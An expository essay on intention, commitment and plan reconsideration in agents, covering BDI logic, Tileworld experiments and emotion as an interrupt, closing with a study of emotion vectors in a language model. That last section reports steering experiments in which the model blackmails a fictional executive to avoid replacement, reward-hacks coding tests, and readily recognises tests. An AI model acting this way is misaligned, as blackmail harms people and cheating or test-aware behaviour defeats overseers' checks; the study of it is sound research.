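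In Psi, an intention is the selected motive together with the plan for satisfying it. A Psi agent does some of what Bratman describes: it looks for means to its goal and keeps acting until it gets there. But the selection threshold is what holds it to the goal, so any strong enough rival motive can displace the intention. This design is reasonable for a steam engine alone on an island, where nobody needs to know when it will arrive and Bratman's argument from coordination with others doesn't apply. The inspection robot works with people who plan around it, so it needs a firmer commitment to its intentions, although holding to a decision also has drawbacks.

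### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Cohen and Levesque don't treat intention as a basic state. They define it in terms of beliefs, goals and time, and their main building block is the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives their definition as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}(\text{P-GOAL}\;x\;p)\;\equiv\;&(\text{GOAL}\;x\;(\text{LATER}\;p))\;\land\;(\text{BEL}\;x\;\lnot p)\;\land\\&[\text{BEFORE}\;((\text{BEL}\;x\;p)\lor(\text{BEL}\;x\;\Box\lnot p))\;\;\lnot(\text{GOAL}\;x\;(\text{LATER}\;p))]\end{aligned}$$

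Here *x* is the agent and *p* is a condition, such as the battery being at 0.9. The first line means that the agent has the goal that *p* become true later and believes that *p* is not true now. The second line means that before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true (the box means "always"). A goal in this logic is more than a wish, because the agent has chosen it and the agent's goals must be consistent with each other.

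Intending to do an action *a* is then a special kind of persistent goal:

$$(\text{INTEND}\;x\;a)\;\equiv\;(\text{P-GOAL}\;x\;[\text{DONE}\;x\;(\text{BEL}\;x\;(\text{HAPPENS}\;a))?;\,a])$$

In words, the agent has a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. The belief condition excludes accidents. If a cleaner's trolley pushes the robot onto the dock, the robot is docked, but it has not carried out its intention to dock. Cohen and Levesque use a similar but more elaborate condition for intending a result, which handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle, but on the way to his uncle's house he is so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian happens to be his uncle, so the uncle is dead, but not in the way the man intended.

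The definition also separates what an agent intends from what it merely expects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt without intending the pain. If she then hears about anaesthetics, she will stop expecting pain without first believing that the pain has happened or is impossible. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal of hers. Creel notes that the definition handles many such cases but, as Cohen and Levesque admit, not all.

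The computer scientist Munindar Singh found three faults in the theory. The most serious concerns a theorem Cohen and Levesque prove about persistent goals. They assume that no agent pursues an unachieved goal forever. An agent can drop a persistent goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. So if it never comes to believe the goal is impossible, it must eventually believe the goal is achieved. If such beliefs are also never wrong, the goal must actually be achieved.

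Singh's counterexample is a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of Mount Everest. Singh could have this goal, never believe it was impossible, and never be wrong about whether Kohl was there. The theorem then implies that Kohl would get to the summit even if neither he nor Singh tried to get him there, because the proof doesn't require anyone to act. By the same reasoning, the robot could stay in the corridor and fill its battery just by having a persistent goal that the battery be full.

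Another fault concerns repeated actions. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal isn't yet true. A robot that has just taken a photograph believes it has done so, and so cannot intend to take another one straight away.

Singh's third example is a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee. For each order, he intends to pick up a cup, fill it and take it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because that depends on which pot is ready. Under the definition, carrying out either intention requires him to believe beforehand that he is about to do its whole sequence of actions. He has no such belief when he picks up the cup, so he cannot carry out either intention in this way, although he is working normally.

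Creel repairs the theory by separating weak intentions from strong ones. An agent weakly intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action with a particular outcome. It strongly intends the action if it also believes that it is about to do the action and get that outcome. The cafeteria worker weakly intends to serve both drinks, and forms a strong intention to serve one of them when he chooses a pot. Including the outcome also lets an agent intend the same action repeatedly, because each blow of an axe, for example, is meant to leave the tree thinner than the last one did. To deal with Kohl, Creel replaces the assumption that the theorem depended on with the assumption that an agent with a weak intention to bring something about will eventually form a strong one, unless it comes to believe that success is impossible. The goal then comes about if the agent is right that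 its plan will work.

After the repair, a weak intention no longer includes the belief that excluded accidents, so Chisholm's nephew fulfils his weak intention when he accidentally runs over his uncle. A strong intention requires the agent to be certain of success. The robot estimates a 0.9 chance of reaching a free charger, so strictly speaking it cannot strongly intend to charge there. A designer can let the robot treat 0.9 as certain, but should then make sure that it keeps checking whether the plan is working.

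### The belief-desire-intention cycle

Other researchers gave intentions a place of their own in the agent. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a program with three stores, for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a queue of events waiting for attention. The program repeats the following steps:

1. **Generate options.** The program reads the queue and lists what the agent could do. If the queue contains a low-battery warning and a call about a vent, the robot could go to either of two docks or go to the vent.
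2. **Deliberate.** It selects some of these options. The robot might choose the nearer dock now and the vent afterwards.
3. **Update the intentions.** It adds the selected options to the store of intentions.
4. **Execute.** If the agent has an intention to perform a single action at this point, it performs it. The robot drives to the end of the corridor.
5. **Collect new events.** It adds whatever has happened in the meantime to the queue, such as a door closing.
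6. **Drop what has succeeded.** It removes satisfied intentions and desires.
7. **Drop what has become impossible.** It removes intentions that the agent can no longer carry out and desires that it can no longer satisfy.

The robot carries out a small part of its plan on each pass and keeps the rest in the store. Deliberation can also select several options at once, whereas Psi's selection rule puts only one motive in control.

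The cycle described above is an idealization, because the agent would have to work out all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and no program is guaranteed to finish doing that. In working systems, programmers write a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a list of actions or subgoals. An intention is a stack of partly completed plans, and the agent can suspend one stack while it works on another.

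Rao and Georgeff applied this design to air traffic in a system called OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. A separate program represented each arriving aircraft, and others modelled the wind or coordinated the traffic, so up to seventy or eighty programs ran at once. A sequencing program worked out the best landing order and gave each aircraft an arrival time. It kept to that sequence until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its time, the program did not recalculate the sequence.

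The robot's promise to arrive at five past three works in the same way. A new calculation might find a slightly better landing order, but the controllers would have to pass new instructions to pilots who were already following the old ones. The 1995 paper shows that the design was workable, but it doesn't compare the results with those of a system that recalculated after every change, so it doesn't show that the design landed aircraft more efficiently.

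### Three commitment rules

In the last two steps of the cycle, an agent's commitment rule determines when it drops an intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three such rules. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or the intended outcome is no longer one of its goals.

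They write the single-minded rule like this:

$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\supset\text{inevitable}\,[\,\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\;\,\mathsf{U}\;\,(\text{BEL}(\varphi)\lor\lnot\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\,]$$

The symbol φ stands for the intended outcome, ◇ means "at some time" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means on every possible future, and "optional" means on at least one. Removing the part after ∨ gives the rule for blind commitment, while replacing the second BEL with GOAL instead gives the open-minded rule.

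Suppose the robot intends to inspect a pipe on the second floor because someone has called about it. The table shows what the robot does with that intention after each of three events.

| Commitment rule | The robot inspects the pipe | The lift fails and there is no other way up | The caller cancels the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
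| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

The open-minded robot gives up when the lift fails because, in this logic, an agent can have only goals it believes it can achieve. When the caller cancels, it drops the intention only if the designer has made cancellation remove the goal. The single-minded robot drives to the second floor anyway, because it still can. Single-mindedness is therefore a poor rule for requests from people, although it suited the landing sequence at Sydney.

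Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention for ever, so a blindly committed agent must eventually believe that it has succeeded. They point out that this follows even if the agent never acts on its intention, which is close to the problem Singh raised with Kohl. They then prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and doesn't lose track of what it expects them to achieve. If its beliefs are true, it will in fact have succeeded.

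An agent can use different rules for its ends and its means. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), show why the relation between means and ends matters. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda and finds the soda sold out but bottled water available. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a well-known programming language for such systems, may drop the goal of quenching its thirst because it cannot take the next step. An agent written in an earlier language that Sardina and Padgham built on may wait indefinitely for more soda. Their own language lets the agent give up on the soda, keep the original goal and buy the water.

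The robot faces the same choice when a trolley blocks the north dock. It should drop the intention to use that dock but keep the intention to charge. An agent in Sardina and Padgham's language keeps its current plan and waits if no other plan is available, because the obstacle may be temporary. Waiting is sensible here as long as the robot has enough charge.

### Whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires

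Some philosophers think that intentions are just beliefs and desires. If someone raises her arm to hail a cab, it is natural to say she does so because she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will get one. There seems to be no need for a separate state called an intention. One can then try to explain an intention to fly home on Sunday as a more complicated mixture of desires and beliefs about Sunday.

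The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to an "interim report". On this view, an intention expresses the agent's judgement of what is desirable, given its current beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, the agent generally has no reason to act as it intended. Classical decision theory leads to a similar policy for machines. When circumstances change, a robot should recalculate the expected value of each option and take the best, so it would have no use for a stored decision.

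Bratman replies that reasoning takes time and other resources, so it can be reasonable for an agent to act on an earlier decision even if it would have chosen differently after thinking again. Suppose the robot's planner needs twenty seconds to compare its options and something relevant changes every fifteen seconds. If the robot restarts the comparison after each change, it never finishes and never moves.

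Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent should recalculate its course of action only occasionally, so it has to store its choice in between. They call these stored choices the agent's intentions. An agent that recalculates after every change risks further changes before it finishes, but it may persist with a plan that no longer works if it never reconsiders. Their argument assumes that the agent can detect potentially significant changes immediately, because storing the choice would save no time if detecting an important change took as long as making a new plan.

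A defender of expected value could include the time and computation that thinking takes, so that the robot works out that reconsidering isn't worthwhile and continues with its plan. This is a fair reply, but the robot still needs a record of that plan. The record affects what the robot does, so on a functional approach it is a state in its own right. Another difficulty, according to *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, is that an agent cannot compare plans straightforwardly by their expected values, and a realistic agent cannot aim to find optimal plans. For example, a plan to charge is not really a rival to a plan to charge and then visit the vent, so choosing the one with the higher value would be misleading.

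Two robots with the same map, beliefs and motives are on the charger, both with their batteries at 0.6. Only one of them decided earlier to charge to 0.9, so it stays while the other leaves. A theory based only on the current strengths of their motives and their beliefs about the building cannot explain the difference.

The first robot's intention is hard to reduce to an extra belief that it will be charging until three, because a robot whose wheels had jammed on the dock might believe the same thing without intending to stay. An extra desire to finish what it has started could keep the first robot on the charger if the desire had enough weight, but it would work like the larger margin, and a strong enough call could still outweigh it. In Bratman's account, an intention helps to determine which options the agent weighs at all, rather than adding another weight. He thinks agents benefit from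 having intentions because this helps them satisfy their desires over the long run.

Cohen and Levesque's theory is a more careful reduction. It defines a persistent goal in terms of beliefs and goals, but also restricts how these may change over time. The argument about the two robots doesn't refute it, because the robots have different conditions for dropping the goal. Rao and Georgeff still prefer to make intention a separate state, partly because a designer can then give different agents different commitment rules. A separate store also lets an engineer look up what the robot has decided. But a robot can have intentions without one, as long as its decisions persist and play the role that Bratman describes.

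### Implementation intentions

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied what people gain from making their intentions more specific. He distinguishes a goal intention, such as intending to write a report, from an implementation intention, which ties an action to a situation in advance. An example is "if it is nine o'clock on Saturday and I am at my desk, I will start writing".

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report over the Christmas holiday about how they had spent Christmas Eve, and told some of them to choose in advance when and where they would write it. These students were much more likely than the others to finish on time. Gollwitzer argues that the chosen situation becomes easier to notice and then prompts the action without much further thought.

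The experimenters changed how much of the plan the students had filled in. Both groups had taken on the same task, so presumably many students in both already intended to write the report. The result is often taken as evidence that intending adds something to wanting, but the experiment didn't test that directly. The result fits Bratman's view that an intention poses a problem of means, and it suggests that people often leave that problem unsolved for too long. It also counts against the idea that only the strength of a person's desire matters, unless choosing a time and place made the students want to write the report more.

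An implementation intention has much the same form as a plan in a belief-desire-intention system, with a triggering event, a condition and an action. The robot could store the rule "when the battery reaches 0.9, drive to the vent". Implementation intentions may help people partly by reminding them to act, which wouldn't benefit a robot that never forgets its intentions. The robot still wouldn't have to work out what to do when the trigger occurs.

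## Deciding when to reconsider an intention

Suppose the robot is on its way to inspect a pipe when a plumber closes off the corridor ahead. Under a single-minded commitment rule, the robot drops the intention once it no longer believes it can reach the pipe. But unless it stops to check its plan, it may go on believing it can reach the pipe until it meets the barrier. Reconsidering all its options after every metre would prevent this, but the robot would get very little done.

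In Rao and Georgeff's cycle, the agent deliberates on every pass. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), add a test before that step to decide whether the agent should deliberate. Ideally, the agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't know that without deliberating, so the designer needs a test that takes less computation than deliberation and is right often enough.

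### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Much of the early evidence comes from Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette built to compare strategies of this kind (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, so a plan to fill a hole can become useless before the agent finishes it.

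*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents with cautious ones in a simplified Tileworld. A bold agent doesn't reconsider until it has finished its current plan, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. The experiments showed that commitment could improve an agent's performance, and later researchers tried to find out when it does.

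In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a more demanding Tileworld. The agent now had to keep itself fuelled, and it scored more for a tile whose shape matched the hole. Pollack tried 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

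The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change, but by a modest margin. The difference was unreliable in the slowest world (*t* = 1.1), clearest at a rate of 20 (*t* = 7.0) and negligible at the fastest rate, 60 (*t* = 0.7). Pollack's explanation is that a slow world presents few new options and leaves plenty of time to think about them. As the world speeds up, ignoring new options saves more time, but missing an opportunity also does more harm. In the fastest world both agents scored very badly, which left little room for a difference.

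Schut and Wooldridge found conditions in which commitment makes an agent less effective. Their agent only had to reach holes on a 20-by-20 grid, and they measured its effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points it could have scored. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better until the world took about 28 steps for each step of the agent, and the cautious agent did better at faster rates. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 time steps. If those are the world's steps, an average hole at a rate of 28 lasted about 21 of the agent's moves, and crossing the grid takes 19. The cautious agent would then have begun to do better at roughly the point where a hole could easily vanish before the agent reached it.

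The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is puzzling when planning takes no time, because planning then shouldn't slow the cautious agent down. Schut and Wooldridge cite the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when little is likely to change, but that doesn't explain why checking the plan would hurt. Perhaps deliberating used up a turn even when planning took no time, or the cautious agent wasted moves by turning aside for nearer holes.

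When planning took time, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it planned again before every move. Planning time probably explains much of the difference from Pollack's results, since reasoning took time in her experiments. Her committed agents could also make an exception for a new option that looked important enough.

Schut and Wooldridge were mainly interested in a third agent, which adapted its commitment. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that had probably appeared since it last deliberated. It kept going if the hole it was heading for was nearer than the result. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, the result is 5, so the agent would continue towards a hole 3 squares away but deliberate again if the hole was 7 squares away.

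When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outscored the other two agents at every rate of change. When a plan took four steps to make, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves, which is still an advantage for a robot whose battery drains as it drives. However, the experimenters told the agent how fast the world was changing, and the inspection robot would have to estimate this from experience.

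### How often to check

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often the robot should check its plan. Suppose each check lowers the robot's utility by *c*, a change makes the plan useless with probability *p* on each step, and each step spent on a useless plan lowers utility by *L*. If the robot checks every *n* steps, the checks lower utility by an average of *c*/*n* per step.

If changes are rare, the chance of one between two checks is about *pn*. On average it comes halfway through, so the robot wastes about *n*/2 steps before it finds out. The expected waste between two checks is therefore *pLn*²/2, or *pLn*/2 per step, which gives a total of

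$$\text{cost per step}\;\approx\;\frac{c}{n}+\frac{pLn}{2}$$

Checking more often reduces the waste but adds to the cost of checks. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$n^{*}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2c}{pL}}$$

Let a step be ten seconds of the robot's time and *L* be 1. A check that takes twenty seconds then uses 2 steps. If *p* is 0.0025, something ruins the plan about once every 67 minutes, and the best interval between checks is √(4/0.0025) = 40 steps, or nearly seven minutes. If *p* is 0.01, this happens about every 17 minutes and the best interval is 20 steps. A fourfold increase in the rate of change only doubles how often the robot should check. An exact calculation gives 41 and 21 steps, so the approximation is good enough here.

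At the lower rate, the robot loses about 10 per cent of its time to checks and dead plans together. The designer doesn't have to get the interval exactly right, since checking every 20 or every 80 steps would raise the loss only to 12.5 per cent. If the robot checked at every step, it would spend twice as long on each check as on the step itself.

The model supports Psi's rule that the securing rate rises as certainty falls. Surprises are evidence that *p* is higher than the agent thought, and a higher *p* calls for more frequent checks. The model gives less support to MicroPsi's rule that an urgent motive lowers the rate. If a check uses only time, urgency makes that time more valuable, but it also makes time spent on a plan that no longer works more valuable, so *c* and *L* rise by the same factor and the best interval between checks stays the same.

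Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent also departed from the model by replanning sooner when planning took longer. The formula implies that an agent should check less often when checks use more resources. Schut and Wooldridge explain the earlier replanning by noting that more can change while the agent is planning, which is a good reason to distrust a plan that took a long time to make. But the rule they gave the agent in Tileworld has no term for the resources used in planning, although their general theory includes one, so the agent could not choose to replan less often to save resources.

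The formula also assumes that the robot can discover a change only by making a full check. Many changes come with warning, such as a fault signal from the lift or a battery that starts to drain unusually fast. A robot that can react to warnings doesn't have to wait for its next scheduled check.

### Emotion as an interrupt

Emotion might help an agent decide when to reconsider an intention. Simon identified emotion with an interrupt system, in which a single processor can detect urgent conditions by checking for them very frequently. After an interruption, the agent may resume its earlier activity or abandon it.

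Simon lists three kinds of urgent need that interrupt people. The first kind comes from outside, like a loud noise, and people notice it more readily when it is intense and unexpected. The second kind is bodily and interrupts once it passes a threshold. The third kind comes from memory, as when an association makes someone anxious. The robot's equivalents might be a falling shelf, a low battery, and a corridor that resembles one where it once got stuck.

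In Simon's account, an agent can end a subgoal without an interrupt when it has reached the subgoal, the result is good enough, time has run out ("impatience"), or a set of methods has failed ("discouragement"). Despite their names, impatience and discouragement need no emotion. A designer can program them as limits, such as five minutes to find a route or three attempts at docking. Both respond to trouble in the robot's current task, whereas an interrupt can be about something unrelated.

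As evidence, Simon notes that sudden, intense stimuli disrupt the brain's electrical activity, and he suggests that they replace the agent's current goals with new ones. He treats bodily arousal as a result of this change, because animals still behave emotionally after losing many of the nerve connections between the brain and the organs involved in arousal. This evidence bears on whether the brain or the body reacts first, but it doesn't show that emotions exist to interrupt.

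Simon's interrupt stops an activity, but the agent still has to work out what to do next. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) proposes that different emotions prepare the agent for different kinds of next step. In this theory, the mind consists of many partly independent processors that exchange two kinds of signal. Some signals have an internal structure that represents something, such as where an obstacle is. Emotion signals are simpler and represent nothing, but they spread through the whole system, as hormones do, and put it into one of a few modes.

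These signals occur at junctures in a plan, typically when the agent's estimate of its chance of success changes. The table lists the theory's five basic emotions, with invented examples for the robot.

| Emotion | Juncture | What the agent tends to do | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | The agent is achieving its subgoals | Continue, with small changes to the plan | It steers round a chair on the way to the dock |
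| Anger | Something frustrates the current plan | Try harder or attack | It pushes against a trolley |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stop, watch or escape | It breaks off an inspection because its battery may not last |
| Sadness | A major plan fails or the agent loses an active goal | Do nothing or look for a new plan | It gives up on charging during a power cut |
| Disgust | Something tastes bad | Reject it or withdraw | It backs away from a corroded dock |

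Only some of these emotions lead the agent to give up what it is doing. A happy or angry agent usually keeps its intention, though an angry one pursues it differently. A design that made the agent reconsider its plans at every emotion would therefore leave out part of the theory. Once the agent has entered a mode, the mode also helps it stay with its new priority until it satisfies or abandons it.

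Oatley and Johnson-Laird separate local difficulties from global ones. An experienced programmer who finds a bug can usually see how to fix it and carries on happily. A novice may not know what went wrong, whether it is safe to try anything, or whether learning the system is worth the effort. The difficulty then affects goals beyond the program, and the novice becomes anxious or angry. Similarly, the robot needs only a small detour to get around a chair in the corridor, but a closed fire door when its battery is low threatens both the inspection and its return.

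The distinction is useful because it limits how often the robot has to reconsider its larger plans. But the robot must still recognise that a difficulty has become global, which can require some of the reasoning the signal is meant to save. Oatley and Johnson-Laird thought researchers would have to simulate the system before they could fully specify how it worked.

### Suspending, resuming and dropping goals

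A designer can also handle interruptions with explicit rules. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that record the state of each goal, such as suspended, and can drop, abort, suspend or resume it. The framework covers goals to achieve something and goals to maintain it. When a leak interrupts the robot's mapping, the robot can suspend the mapping and use the record to resume it later. If it kept no such record, it might lose the goal without deciding to drop it, as agents built on language models can.

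Leask, Alechina and Logan, in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, point out that the 2014 framework leaves the decision of when to use these operations to a deliberation function it doesn't specify. Their model, GROVE, replaces that function with a choice between possible futures. On every cycle, the agent updates its beliefs and goals and considers the orders in which it could carry out the steps of its plans. It finds the orders it most prefers among those it can still carry out, and takes the next step in one of them. It also keeps as much of its completed work as it can, to avoid repeating steps unnecessarily.

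In GROVE, the robot could interrupt its mapping for the leak and return to it later just because it preferred that order of steps. The model defines precisely what a rational agent should do with its goals, given the preferences a developer supplies. But GROVE recomputes its options on every cycle, like a cautious agent in Tileworld, and its definition of rationality ignores the time this takes. There are 184,756 ways to interleave two ten-step plans, and more than five trillion ways to interleave three. A program would need some shortcut to avoid listing them all.

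A method that needs less computation is to estimate how far the agent has got with each goal. Most belief-desire-intention systems record a goal only as complete or incomplete. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes how to estimate progress from the resources a goal needs and the effects it should bring about. If the robot has inspected nine of ten radiators when a routine call arrives, it can inspect the last one before responding, but if it has inspected only one, it may do better to suspend the job.

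An agent can use the same estimates to predict problems. In one example, a Mars rover must always keep enough charge to return to its base. If continuing an experiment would break that condition, the rover should suspend or abort the experiment before its battery gets too low. A similar rule would let the inspection robot turn back in time without anything like anxiety. Its estimate could still be wrong, and the 2022 method considers each goal separately, so it doesn't account for how goals affect one another.

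In a paper forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objects that detailed principles for reconsidering intentions have been either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. The adaptive agent's rule is too specific, since it uses distances to holes, and GROVE appears to be too demanding. An emotional interrupt could avoid both problems if a few general cues, such as surprise or repeated failure, worked across many tasks. In *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2007) make the related argument that a model of human emotions can help an agent narrow down choices that its decision-making leaves open.

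### False alarms and missed changes

The interval model can show how accurate an emotional interrupt has to be. In the busier building, a change ruins the plan about every 17 minutes, and with scheduled checks alone the robot loses 20 per cent of its time. An alarm that responds to surprise could make the robot check its plan at once. Suppose this alarm catches nine changes out of ten but also goes off needlessly about once every 50 steps, or roughly every eight minutes.

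False alarms then take up 4 per cent of the robot's time and correct ones about 2 per cent. The robot still needs scheduled checks for changes the alarm misses, but it can now make them every 63 steps. These checks and the remaining waste take up about 6 per cent. The total is about 12 per cent, so the alarm is well worth having. If it went off falsely every 10 steps, the total would be about 28 per cent, and the robot would do better without it. With these invented figures, the alarm stops being useful when false alarms come more often than about once every three minutes.

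Mistakes do more harm if the alarm controls the robot's actions directly. A robot dodging a falling object can't wait twenty seconds for its planner, and reversing a metre unnecessarily does little harm. But abandoning an inspection because a door slammed could waste an hour's work. The designer could let the alarm suspend the current intention and trigger only quick, reversible actions, then use an explicit rule to decide whether to drop that intention. After a false alarm, the robot would resume where it stopped.

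A crude signal can also make the robot reconsider the wrong plans. If surprise at a closed door makes it reconsider everything, the robot may cancel the vent visit it promised for five past three, although the door affects only its route to the charger. The robot could limit this by recording which beliefs each plan depends on and reconsidering only the plans the surprise affects. Checking those records takes a little longer than responding to a general alarm, but far less time than planning everything again.

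Repeated warnings need their own rule. If the fire door stays shut and the battery stays low, the same warning could interrupt every new attempt to plan a way out, a case of perturbance. After checking its plan in response to a warning, the robot could ignore further warnings of the same kind until the situation gets worse or a set time passes. The set time should be shorter when the battery is nearly empty, because the robot would have less time to correct a mistaken decision to keep going.

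## Testing a language model for emotion-like states

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If it has emotion-like states, they developed during training; no designer programmed them. An evaluator therefore has to search for them in the model's internal workings, whereas an engineer can look up the inspection robot's selection threshold in its program.

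The way language models are trained gives some reason to expect emotion-like states in them. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of human writing, and it can predict an angry customer's next sentence more easily if it represents the customer as angry. They then train it further to write the replies of an AI assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model may reuse what it has learned about human emotion when it writes as the assistant. They looked for evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

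### From stories to emotion vectors

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers updates in turn. An emotion vector is a direction in these activations, meaning a particular pattern of higher and lower numbers, that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues took five steps to find such vectors:

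1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug".
2. They had Claude write 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. This comes to 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, thought and noticed.
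3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. They averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions.
5. They removed patterns that also varied in text without emotion.

If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion *e*, the fourth step gives the vector

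$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

Suppose the list had only three numbers. If the "desperate" stories averaged (5, 2, 1) and all the stories together averaged (5, 1, 3), the "desperate" vector would be the difference, (0, 1, −2). The first number becomes 0 because it is equally high in every story, perhaps since they are all short fiction.

In the fifth step, the researchers used dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help and neither shows any feeling. They found the directions in which activations varied most across these dialogues, took enough of them to account for half the variation, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

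A researcher can then measure how active a vector is at a token by how far the activations there point in its direction. Sofroniew and colleagues first did this on a large collection of documents that had not been used to make the vectors, and each vector was most active on passages about its own emotion. In a harder test, they changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Vectors that merely detected emotional words would not have responded to a change in the dose.

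### Steering the model's preferences

A vector can respond to emotional text without affecting what the model does. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers use steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + sN\hat v$$

*h* stands for the activations at a token, $\hat v$ is the emotion vector scaled to a length of 1, *N* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and *s* is the steering strength. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is a twentieth as long as the average activation. A negative strength pushes the activations away from the emotion.

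To measure the model's preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, some appealing and some harmful, and asked the model which of two it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders. They converted the 4,032 answers into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

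They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the vectors were on the words describing the activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). These correlations don't show that the vectors influence the choice. The model might represent fraud as hostile but reject it for another reason, such as its training to refuse harmful requests.

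For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32 and steered the model only on the words describing one group. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 212 points above an opponent should win about 77 per cent of games, and one rated 303 points below should win about 15 per cent. Across 35 vectors, those whose readings had better predicted preference also tended to shift it more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

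This is good evidence that the model uses something in these vectors when it chooses, but the steering strength of 0.5 was very high. The researchers also steered the model with "blissful" and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people. At a strength of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

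The effect also seems to depend largely on valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. When Claude rated the valence of all 171 words, the ratings correlated strongly with how well each vector predicted preference (r = 0.76). So the experiment shows that making an option seem pleasant raises its ranking, but it gives little evidence about whether the model treats fear differently from sadness.

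### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The researchers also tested for harmful behaviour, using much weaker steering. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers tested whether Alex would threaten to expose him. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises too readily that it is being tested.

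In another test, the model has to write code that passes a set of checks, but no honest solution can pass them all. For example, it has to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in each test list rise in equal steps, so the model can pass with a shortcut that gives wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive in one scenario and cheated on this coding task, with a steering strength of 0.05 in each direction.

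| Behaviour | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each column is a separate run. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, attribute the 72 per cent to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, but raising "desperate" alone produced that rate. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 22 per cent as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper reports that rate for this scenario.

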